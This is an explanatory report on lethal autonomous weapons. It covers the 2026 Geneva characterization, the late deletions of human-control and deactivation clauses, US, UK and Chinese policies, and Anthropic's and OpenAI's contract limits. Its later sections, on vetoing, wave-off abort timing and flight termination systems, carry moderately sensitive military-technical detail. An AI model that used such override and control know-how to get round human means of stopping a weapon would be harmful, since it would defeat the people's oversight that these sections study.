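# Limits on autonomous weapons: human override, protection of the override against tampering, and protected targets

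## What are autonomous weapons, and what rules apply to them now?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a person carrying out those steps. Diplomats call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS), and campaigners call them "killer robots". Navies have relied on such guns against incoming missiles since the 1980s. Drones that find their own targets are newer. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say these drones have been used in a few conflict zones but not yet widely.

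No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general law of armed conflict covers them, as it covers any weapon, and states have argued for more than a decade over whether to add rules. Three of the limits that governments, lawyers and engineers have proposed directly concern what the weapon does once it is in use: a person must be able to stop it, an enemy or intruder must not be able to take over or block the means of stopping it, and it must never target certain people and objects. How much difference each limit would make depends on what the weapon does by itself and what its users still do.

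### What the weapon does and what people do

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role in promoting the law of armed conflict, defines autonomous weapons by their autonomy in two "critical functions", selecting a target and attacking it. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) used this definition in a draft resolution. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking includes any use of force, whether it destroys the target or only disables it. PACE distinguished autonomous weapons from remote-controlled ones, which a person controls throughout, and from automatic ones, which run through a fixed process.

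The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many American and allied warships, goes through the steps in a few seconds. Its radar picks up an object. A computer works out the object's speed and course and compares them with a target profile, the set of sensed characteristics that the weapon treats as indicating a target. For the Phalanx, that is roughly something fast that is heading for the ship. If several objects fit, the computer ranks them and picks one. The gun fires, and the radar follows both the bullets and the target so that the computer can correct the aim. The gun fires at whatever fits the profile, without recognising a missile as a sailor would.

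How much a person does during this sequence varies. With a "human in the loop", a person must approve each attack. The Patriot air defence missile system can work this way. Its radar and computers detect, track and classify aircraft and missiles, but it does not fire until an operator orders it to. A weapon in this mode is not acting autonomously, although the operator may depend heavily on the machine's classification.

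A "human on the loop" supervises a weapon that will attack unless the operator stops it, whereas a weapon that needs the operator's approval will not fire if the operator does nothing. The Patriot also has an automatic mode, in which the battery engages threats that meet its criteria unless an operator intervenes. The crew of a Phalanx can also let the gun fire automatically and still order it to hold fire. *CCW/GGE.1/2019/WP.7 (2019)*, a working paper for the diplomats' expert group, lists supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate as "absolute minimum requirements" for countering the risk of unpredictable behaviour. It also warns that the design must leave time for a meaningful intervention, and that "even that is no panacea".

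With a "human out of the loop", a person only activates the weapon. Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds a target. It searches for signals from air defence radars and dives into the transmitter. The people who launch it choose the area, the time and the kind of target, but not the particular radar, and they may not know where that radar is.

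These labels describe how a weapon is used better than they describe the weapon itself. A Patriot crew can switch from approving attacks to supervising them by changing a setting, and many loitering munitions, unlike the Harpy, send video to an operator who picks the target. The labels also don't reliably show how much control a person has. A supervisor with two seconds to react may have no more control over an attack than someone who pressed a start button an hour earlier.

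### The characterization of September 2026

States disagreed for years over how to describe autonomous weapons in a legal text. They worked on a description in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons. Paragraph 25 of the group's final report, listed by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, contains an agreed description.

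The legal scholar Aurel Sari reproduces a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Such a system is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

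The mention of loss of life comes from a dispute over the word "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* recounts that some participants in the 2025 talks objected that lethality is an effect of using a weapon, not a characteristic of it, and that autonomous weapons also injure people and destroy objects. At the time, the chair responded by defining "lethal" as the capacity to cause death, so that a weapon would still count as lethal even if someone used it against an empty building.

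The final version still classifies a system by what it is capable of doing. Before the group adopted the report, its chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, read several understandings into the record, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The chair explained that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement. The purpose a system was designed for and its primary function do not matter; the group had considered proposals to take such factors into account and had not adopted them. Taken literally, this covers a ship's gun that can fire by itself, even when the crew fires it by hand. It also covers a gun built to hit missiles if that gun could kill a pilot.

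The chair also clarified the phrase "specific group of targets", which appears in a sub-paragraph of paragraph 25 and helps to distinguish weapons that select their own targets from weapons whose targets people have already selected. The phrase refers to a group that the personnel who plan, decide on or carry out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. It does not cover a general category, so if the personnel specify only "tanks" and the system determines which tanks to attack, the system still falls within the characterization. An earlier draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), already contained part of this idea, that a weapon does not fall outside the characterization just because a person sets the parameters of a target.

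A missile that officers send against one column of tanks they have located would therefore seem to fall outside the rules, even if the missile selects which tank to hit. The chair's statement leaves open how well the officers must know the column and how old their information may be. A state that wanted to keep a weapon outside the rules would have some room to describe a category of targets as a group.

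Sari's criticism begins with the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components, so a component counted only if it had a meaningful link to the weapon. Sari gives the example of a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have been part of the weapon. The chair maintained that the new phrase means the same thing and that delegations would be less likely to interpret it in different ways. Sari doubts this because, in a modern network, one sensor may find a candidate target, another may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. These components can "operate together" without anyone having designed them as a single weapon, and it is not always possible to determine in advance which combination makes up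 the system.

The word "capable" broadens the definition further, Sari argues, since a sensor might count simply because it can contribute to an attack. States that have joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out much of the modern law on attacks, must review the legality of new weapons under its Article 36. On a literal reading of the definition, they might have to review assets that are not weapons. Sari says the drafters may not have intended this breadth, but does not call it a flaw in itself. In practice, a stop command also needs a recipient, and a network whose parts keep changing roles may have no single machine to switch off.

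### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, governs who and what may be attacked and how. It does not prohibit autonomous weapons as a class. Three of its rules matter most in this debate, and one example can illustrate all three. Suppose a commander wants to destroy an enemy ammunition lorry parked beside a market.

Distinction requires the commander to direct the attack at the lorry, which is a military objective, and never at the traders or their stalls. It also rules out a weapon that nobody can aim specifically at the lorry. Even though the lorry is a lawful target, proportionality forbids the attack if the commander expects civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage of destroying it. The duty to take precautions requires the commander to do what is feasible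 to spare civilians, which includes checking that the lorry belongs to the enemy's forces, choosing a smaller warhead, waiting until the market closes, and calling off the attack if it becomes clear that the lorry is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive.

Suppose the commander instead sends a loitering munition to search the district for an hour, with a target profile for military lorries. The rules still bind the commander, not the machine, but the commander has to apply them before launch, without knowing which lorry the munition will find or where. If a lorry pulls up beside the market in the fortieth minute, the commander may not have considered the market when deciding to launch. Unless the commander limited the search to an area and period in which this could not happen, someone must be able to notice the change and stop the attack.

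Most international lawyers regard these three rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined Additional Protocol I. The duty to review new weapons is more contested. Türkiye, which is not a party to the protocol, told the GGE that each state should conduct such reviews according to its own obligations. It added that it had accepted the report's "must" clauses without conceding that they reflect settled custom. That reservation also covers the report's clauses on human control.

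### The search for a treaty

The CCW consists of a framework treaty and five protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Rules on autonomous weapons would fit naturally in a sixth protocol. The obstacle is as much procedural as political, because the 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) put autonomous weapons on their programme in 2013, held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then moved the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Proposals before the group ranged from a binding instrument to no further legal measures. In November 2023 the parties narrowed the group's task, asking it to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument"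 without prejudging what kind of instrument that would be, according to the United Nations' *CCW/MSP/2025/8* (2025).

The group held thirty days of formal meetings on this between 2024 and 2026, working from the chair's successive drafts, known as the rolling text. On the last evening the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The report is therefore dated 4 September, although the session ended in the early hours of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, considered the report significantly watered down.

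The following week, In den Bosch presented the outcome as "a monumental result" at a meeting recorded in the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Austria's delegate said the outcome was well below Austria's expectations because a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and important paragraphs had been removed. Austria still wanted to use the agreed elements as the basis for negotiating a protocol.

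The subject also reached the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto but resolutions of this kind are not binding. In November 2023 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a first resolution on autonomous weapons (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). In 2024 the full Assembly passed a further resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions; according to the United Nations record, Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for the latest text in the First Committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* and the journalist Magnus Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*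 (2026).

States can vote for such a resolution without supporting a treaty, so a better measure of support for a treaty is a count by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

Seven of them, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, came to the CCW's Review Conference of 16 to 20 November 2026 with a plan for twenty-five days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower plan with fifteen days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority backed a protocol by 2028. Løvold writes for Lex International, which advocates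 a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates said outside closed meetings, but this is the most detailed account of how the plan failed.

Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the talks had gone into overtime and that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal. At about two on Saturday morning the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by half past three both were gone. According to Løvold's report, the remaining text was a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

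The Associated Press story on ABC News also reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. Jurist adds that the GGE will do the work in 2027 and 2028, and that states postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until after the drafting. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the compromise a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of 2026.

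The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions, and according to the Associated Press, both it and Russia wanted more freedom to develop the weapons. Türkiye said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. China was less committal, telling the September meeting that it supported developing rules within the CCW and wanted a mandate acceptable to all.

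Russia gave its reasons at the same United Nations meeting. It said that IHL already applies in full, that there are no convincing arguments for further restrictions, and that autonomous weapons have advantages that could reduce harm in war. It accepted that human control is an important means of complying with IHL, but insisted that each state should decide the forms and methods of that control. This is its main disagreement with Austria, whose delegate asked for legal clarity and warned against a "myriad of national approaches". If existing law already settled how much control a commander must keep, there would be little left for each state to decide. A defender of the Russian view could reply that IHL often works this way, since it obliges commanders to verify their targets and mostly leaves the method to them. That reply is fair when a soldier checks the target through binoculars, but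 less convincing when a weapon's verification consists of a profile that someone wrote months before the attack.

The treaty's supporters could leave the CCW and negotiate without the states that object, as other governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Løvold argues that supporters now have to negotiate elsewhere. But a treaty binds only the states that join it. The United States, Russia and China have stayed out of both of those bans, and all three are developing autonomous weapons.

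## What control must a person keep under the proposed rules?

A human override is any means by which a person can prevent, interrupt or end an attack by an autonomous weapon. The GGE's drafts deal with overrides indirectly, through a general requirement of human judgement and control followed by a list of measures for putting it into practice. One of those measures is the ability to switch a weapon off. Between December 2025 and September 2026 delegates reworded the general requirement and cut much of the list.

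National policies and company contracts also tend to focus on human judgement over the use of force. A commander can exercise that judgement before launching a weapon that nobody can then recall.

### The control clauses in three versions

The control clauses are paragraphs 6 and 7 of Box III in the 18 December 2025 version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025); the chair renumbered paragraphs from draft to draft. Under paragraph 6, "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" so that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law. Paragraph 7 lists measures by which states "should" ensure it. They should operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations. They should also limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control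 the effects. The system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention.

Under paragraph 7D, states should ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. Because of the "and/or", a state could satisfy the clause with a loitering munition that destroys itself after an hour and accepts no commands before then. The mechanism would limit how long the danger lasts, but a commander who saw a school bus enter the search area after ten minutes could not stop the weapon. The clause also does not define "timely", which might mean a second for a ship's gun and several minutes for a munition that searches all afternoon.

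Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that paragraphs 6 and 7 did not make clear that a lack of human control warrants a prohibition. A weapon that nobody could stop would therefore have gone against a recommendation at most, unless its users also could not anticipate and limit its effects, in which case paragraph 2 of the same box prohibited its use.

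The draft report that UNODA lists under 7 July 2026 gathered the measures in paragraph 36. Bonnie Docherty's summary of them on 1 September, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), included "the ability to deactivate or neutralize" the weapon. It did not mention timeliness or self-destruction, though a summary may leave out such details. The ICRC valued the specific measures in paragraph 36 because they showed how to exercise human judgement and control in practice. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states not to lose "the current level of detail".

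The proposed rules lost a good deal of the human control they had required. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21), compares the chair's text of June 2026 with the final report published on 14 September. The deletions it lists include the limit on the number of engagements and the clause that prevented a weapon's target or mission parameters from changing materially without a human's action or approval. Türkiye's delegate was still interpreting that clause, as paragraph 36D, a few hours before the group adopted the report, so negotiators must have removed or rewritten it very late.

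It is less clear whether the final version kept the deactivation clause. The clause is not on Human Rights Watch's list of what was removed, or on the Washington Post's list as relayed by Yu (2026) in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*. But neither Human Rights Watch nor Yu reports that it survived.

| | Rolling text, December 2025 | Draft report, July 2026 | Final report, September 2026 |
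|---|---|---|---|
| General requirement | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| Stopping the weapon | Timely deactivation and/or a built-in mechanism | Ability to deactivate or neutralise | Not on Human Rights Watch's list of deletions |
| Changes to the mission | No significant change by the system without human intervention | Only a human can change target and mission parameters | Deleted, according to Hankyoreh 21 |
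| Number of engagements | Limited | Limited | Limit deleted, according to Hankyoreh 21 |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard | Part of the human assessment | Deleted |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Absent | Required | Deleted |

### The dispute over the capacity to act

The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the debate on a new paragraph 36 that the chair proposed for the final session. The paragraph would let people exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects of the attack that using the weapon would comply with IHL.

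Pakistan's delegate objected to the word "provided" because a state could meet the requirement by determining in good faith, before launch, that an attack would be lawful, even if no one could restrain the weapon afterwards. The commander whose munition searches for lorries near a market would have complied at the moment of launch. Norway's delegate shared the worry and linked it to the duty of constant care in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which in Norway's view requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change.

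Ireland had proposed different wording that morning, under which people would make the necessary judgements and "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the system's operation. The proposal stated that this did not imply constant direct human control. Norway wanted to add that the capacity must extend to cases where changing circumstances require a reassessment. Of the proposals under discussion, this came closest to requiring an override.

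Singapore's delegate considered it unworkable to require that people be able to give effect to their judgement throughout. The delegate argued that this would apparently require constant control of the weapon, which contradicts the idea of autonomy. In air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds, the delegate thought a human would probably lack the cognitive ability to intervene meaningfully.

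That is a sound objection to requiring a person to intervene between detection and firing, but a weaker one to the Irish wording, because an air defence battery may operate for days. During that time its crew can stop it from firing while an airliner passes, restrict it to one sector of the sky, or switch it back to a mode in which they approve each shot. These actions give effect to their judgement while the system is operating. Norway's delegate read the wording in this more modest way, as meaning that if the law requires a judgement at a certain point, people must be able to apply the outcome to the system at that point. Still, "throughout the operation" is a broad phrase, and a government whose ships depend on automatic guns had some reason to want the narrower meaning written down.

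Israel's delegate went further than Singapore's and also opposed the chair's milder version. Israel feared that readers would take "human judgement and control" as a single concept that meant ongoing human control over the system's operation. In its view, people can exercise judgement when they design the system, set its operating parameters, plan the mission and decide to activate it. It argued that IHL does not require a human determination for each use, and proposed to keep only the condition that the use of the weapon "will comply with applicable IHL". The paragraph would then have added little, since states must comply with IHL anyway.

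The ICRC accepted part of this argument, agreeing with Switzerland, Ireland and France that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. But according to the ICRC, the law does require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. It sees this requirement as following from existing rules, under which users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons.

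Under the ICRC's standard, control over effects requires an override in some attacks but not in others, and the commander has to work out which. A missile that flies for two minutes towards a warship on an empty sea may not need one, because little can change before it arrives. A munition that searches a town for an hour usually does. This seems to me the most defensible of the positions, although it gives engineers no fixed specification to build to.

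The delegates also argued over word order. The chair changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement", which Israel and the United Kingdom welcomed. The British delegate said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep a weapon within the law. Pakistan's delegate answered that people set the area, the duration and the target profile and keep the ability to deactivate the weapon, so all of that control is human. The delegate added that if the text attached "human" only to judgement, readers might conclude that a machine could control itself. Norway called the change "already a major concession" but was prepared to accept it if the rest of the package made the human role clear.

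The order of "judgement" and "control" matters for the override because of what some delegations mean by control. According to Hankyoreh 21, Pakistan told the group in September 2025 that judgement covers questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Control is the ability to act on the answers, including by stopping an attack in progress. Under that definition, human control includes an override. If control can also be technical, a timer or a boundary programmed into the weapon may be enough.

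The United States had opposed the paired terms since at least 2025. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States argued that states interpret the terms differently and that combining them "in a single package" leaves even more room for interpretation. It preferred to set out the existing requirements of IHL and specific measures for carrying them out.

Delegations also disagreed about whether the measures were obligatory. The ICRC insisted that all of them were necessary, and noted that some required only that a user be able to do something, not that the user do it. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Israel wanted the list to begin with "can include, where appropriate". The chair's introduction to the list adopted neither position, which Norway's delegate called "quite clever". Pakistan's delegate accepted this ambiguity,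 asking that the group at least not make the measures optional if it could not make them mandatory. So even if the deactivation clause stayed in the text, a state could describe it as one tool among several.

### The last two days

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft that moved the control clauses to paragraphs 34 to 37. The transcript of that day's meeting, the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), shows that South Korea and Canada were ready to accept the draft. Switzerland's delegate called it the minimum basis for moving forward and warned that further deletions would endanger the whole package. The chair sent the control clauses to an informal meeting that evening.

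The Washington Post's account of what followed relies on anonymous sources. As Yu relays it, American and Russian diplomats revised the text intensively during the last fifteen hours. Each brought about ten legal experts to a closed meeting, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. The deleted passages included requirements for human review before an attack on targets selected by AI and for the weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. The US State Department and the Russian Foreign Ministry did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

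Hankyoreh 21 reports that Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear. Türkiye argued that absolute predictability is unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. The group also dropped the prohibition on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. The United States considered it redundant because another paragraph already required compliance with the law. Israel argued that international humanitarian law requires a reasonable assessment based on the information available before an attack, not foresight of the weapon's effects. Austria's delegate found the late opposition hard to understand because the clause had long been in the text without any delegation challenging it.

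These deletions weaken the case for relying on decisions made before launch. Israel and Singapore could reasonably argue that a careful commander exercises control by choosing the area, the time and the target profile, but those choices provide control only to the extent that the commander can predict what the weapon will do within them. The less predictable the weapon is, the more important it is that someone can stop it. The final report lacks the clauses on predictability and sets no clear duty to provide an override, so it relies heavily on the general law to fill both gaps.

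Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate said how Türkiye understood the references to control and human judgement, according to the UN transcript. On this reading, they create no legal standard beyond existing international humanitarian law and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The clause on mission parameters would still let a weapon act autonomously within parameters that a human had authorised, for instance to navigate or protect itself. No other delegation responded at the meeting. That does not mean they agreed, but a government that later wanted to field a weapon without a stop command could cite the statement.

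According to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch told the Review Conference's preparatory committee that the report contains a requirement of control and human judgement and "relevant measures in this regard". States that want an override in every weapon will have to secure it during the drafting planned for 2027 and 2028. They can build on the report's general requirement, though the report is not binding.

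### What national policies require

The clauses deleted in Geneva resemble provisions in United States policy, as the Washington Post noted in the story relayed by Yu. The defence department reissued that policy, Directive 3000.09, in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have long explained that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. The appropriate level varies with the weapon and the circumstances.

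The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operators. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. A weapon that stops automatically when its time runs out complies with this rule, even if no person intervenes. The directive also calls for an interface that gives trained operators clear procedures for turning the system's functions on and off. This comes closer to an override, but it does not guarantee that an operator can reach the weapon once it is in flight. A separate provision covers weapons that lose communication.

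Under the directive, senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before its development and again before its fielding. The directive exempts certain defensive weapons, such as guns that protect a crewed ship or base from sudden or massed attacks, if operators supervise them and can intervene. This exemption encourages developers to provide an override for those weapons. For other weapons, the department can approve designs that give operators no way to intervene after launch.

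This policy may change, because President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update it within ninety days. Yu reported on 27 September that the new guidelines had not appeared. A government can follow a rule as policy and still refuse to accept it as law, so the American position in Geneva was less contradictory than it looks. But because the department can revise or waive its own directive and could not change a treaty alone, the directive offers a less lasting guarantee than a treaty would.

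The United Kingdom's policy, set out in the defence ministry's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry explained that this could mean supervising the system in real time or setting its operating parameters. The second option needs no override and is consistent with what the British delegate argued in Geneva four years later.

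China's 2022 working paper to the GGE distinguished unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones, which humans can suspend at any time. This is the most explicit override requirement among the three policies. But the category of unacceptable weapons is narrow. China described them by five characteristics, including lethality, the absence of human control throughout the mission and the impossibility of termination. If a weapon must have all five to count as unacceptable, a manufacturer could take it out of the category by adding an off switch, even if people would have little time to use it.

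The two governments reportedly moved closer in November 2026, when Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Even if Bessent's account is accurate, "involved" could describe an officer who approves a target list in the morning and has no contact with the weapons in the afternoon. An understanding between President Biden and Xi in November 2024 was narrower and easier to interpret, because it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons and both governments recorded it in writing.

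### Limits in company contracts

A company that supplies AI to a military can also set conditions on its use. Anthropic, which had a contract with the US defence department worth up to $200 million, prohibited the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of people in the United States and for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use the models for all lawful purposes. It held that the law and the government, not suppliers, should set the limits on military operations.

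Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle and accepted that they might prove critical for national defence. He objected that current AI models were not reliable enough to power them, and that such weapons needed oversight that did not yet exist. The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that his department would treat the company as a supply-chain risk, a label normally associated with foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the measures in court.

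Anthropic's condition was stricter in one respect than any of the government texts, because it ruled out using the models in weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement, even if a person could override them. But it applied only to one company's models, and the department could turn to another supplier. It also allowed extensive use of AI in targeting. Yu cites a Washington Post report that the US military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. Software that proposes targets is not an autonomous weapon if people then decide which of them to attack, but staff who handle a thousand proposals in a day may have little time to examine each one.

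The department's defenders had a reasonable point about authority. Elected governments answer for how they wage war, and a company's terms of use are a poor substitute for legislation because executives can change them and the public can't vote on them. But Amodei's argument about reliability does not depend on who holds that authority. A manufacturer that believes its product will fail in a certain use has grounds to refuse to supply it for that purpose, even if the law permits it.

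OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on the day of the department's split with Anthropic. The passages OpenAI published bar the department from using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The limit therefore depends on those rules. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement but lets the department decide what is appropriate. If the revised directive requires less, OpenAI's contractual limit could also become weaker.

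## In what ways can a person stop an autonomous weapon?

An officer can stop an attack by refusing to approve it, vetoing it before the weapon fires, recalling the weapon in flight, or making the weapon safe if it comes to rest without exploding. Refusal needs no equipment, but recall requires a radio link, a weapon that can still turn away, and enough time for it to do so. Engineers can also build in limits that work without an order from a person, and the law on mines has required such limits since 1907.

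### Refusing and vetoing

Withholding approval is the most dependable override, because the weapon does not attack if the operator hesitates, leaves the desk or loses the radio link. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states had acquired, and found that manufacturers advertise most such weapons as needing an operator to authorise each strike. One example is the tube-launched Switchblade. Its American manufacturer, AeroVironment, requires a person to take part in arming it, according to Defense Advancement's *AeroVironment Unveils New Loitering Missile System*.

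The operator has to know what the object is and who is near it. Often the only evidence is the picture from the munition's camera, and software may already have labelled the objects in it. The model in AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600 Block 2* detects and classifies vehicles, aircraft, ships and people by itself. If it labels a bread van as a military lorry, the operator has to spot the mistake in the same picture. Bode and Watts argue that automated targeting may make control over particular attacks "more nominal than meaningful", though they acknowledge that there is little public information about what operators actually do.

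If a weapon attacks unless its operator vetoes the attack, it will also attack when the operator is inattentive or the screen is broken. Suppose an air defence system announces a target ten seconds before firing. If the picture takes a second to appear and the veto takes another second to take effect, the operator has eight seconds to notice the target, work out what it is and decide. Five targets at once would leave 1.6 seconds for each. An operator who takes longer than eight seconds to realise that a target is an airliner is too late to prevent the launch, and can then stop the attack only if the missile accepts an abort command.

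### Calling off a weapon in flight

AeroVironment calls its abort function a "wave-off". According to Seapower, an operator who sees non-combatants too close to the target can cancel the attack, then send the munition in again if the situation changes. The company kept the function and encrypted data links in the new models it announced in October 2025, according to ASDNews' *AV Unveils Next Generation of Switchblade Loitering Munition* (2025).

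Defense Advancement says the operator can cancel an attack "within seconds of impact", which could mean two seconds or ten. The larger Switchblade attacks at up to 185 kilometres an hour, or about 51 metres a second. At that speed, it is about 260 metres from the target five seconds before impact and about 100 metres away two seconds before. The command has to arrive and the munition has to pull out of its dive within that distance, so no override can protect a child who runs into the street one second before impact.

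Distance adds a delay. *Modern Beyond Line of Sight T&E with Autonomous Systems* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2025) gives a minimum of 240 milliseconds for a signal relayed through a satellite in geostationary orbit. The picture has to reach the operator before a command can go back, so the round trip takes about half a second. In that time a Switchblade would cover 25 metres, and a missile flying at 1,000 metres a second would cover nearly 500.

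A wave-off also leaves an armed aircraft in the air. Before its battery runs out, the operator has to find it another target, bring it down somewhere harmless or destroy it. The larger Switchblade's battery lasts fifty minutes or more.

A weapon that can fly for hours can still have an abort function. Israel Aerospace Industries makes the Harpy, which searches for radars by itself, and the Harop. Both can fly for up to nine hours. People can supervise the Harop remotely and abort its mission, according to DefenseMirror's *Precision in the Skies*.

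### How test ranges stop a missile

Missile test ranges use a much more demanding kind of override. During a test, a range safety officer tracks the missile and sends a command to end the flight if the missile is about to leave its assigned area. The officer needs to know where the missile is as well as how to stop it, so US aviation guidance in the Federal Register (2025) treats a flight safety system as two systems, one for termination and one for tracking and telemetry.

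In older designs, a ground station transmits a continuous radio tone. Under the range's rules, losing this tone may count as a failure and end the missile's flight after a set delay. This form of lost-link behaviour suits a range because a stray missile might kill someone, which is worse than the financial loss of destroying it.

Agte and colleagues give the required reliability of the termination components as 0.999 with 95 per cent confidence. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, because a component that failed once in a thousand uses would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing that many. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) sets tests for individual parts, including batteries and connectors. A treaty could likewise set a reliability and a confidence level for the stop function and leave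 manufacturers to prove that they meet them. The GGE's rolling text of December 2025 has no such figure.

The range system has a narrower task than a battlefield override, though. It keeps a missile inside a boundary and does not help anyone judge a target. Ranges install it for tests, and the US military still has a team making termination units for the HARM, an anti-radar missile that went out of production in the early 2000s, so that it can keep testing the missile. In war, breaking up a missile over a town might only shift the damage to another street.

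Traditional range systems also depend on a direct line of sight, which Agte and colleagues say is typically lost at 40 to 60 kilometres. Relay aircraft and satellites extend the range but add cost, delay and parts that can fail. NASA therefore began developing onboard units that decide whether to end a flight, and flew the first on a sounding rocket in April 2006. Before the flight, planners set boundaries and load them into the unit. The unit works out its position from satellite navigation and motion sensors, compares it with the boundaries and ends the flight if the vehicle breaks a rule. These units are now standard on NASA and US Space Force launches, while the other American services still rely mostly on an officer with a radio.

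### Making a weapon safe afterwards

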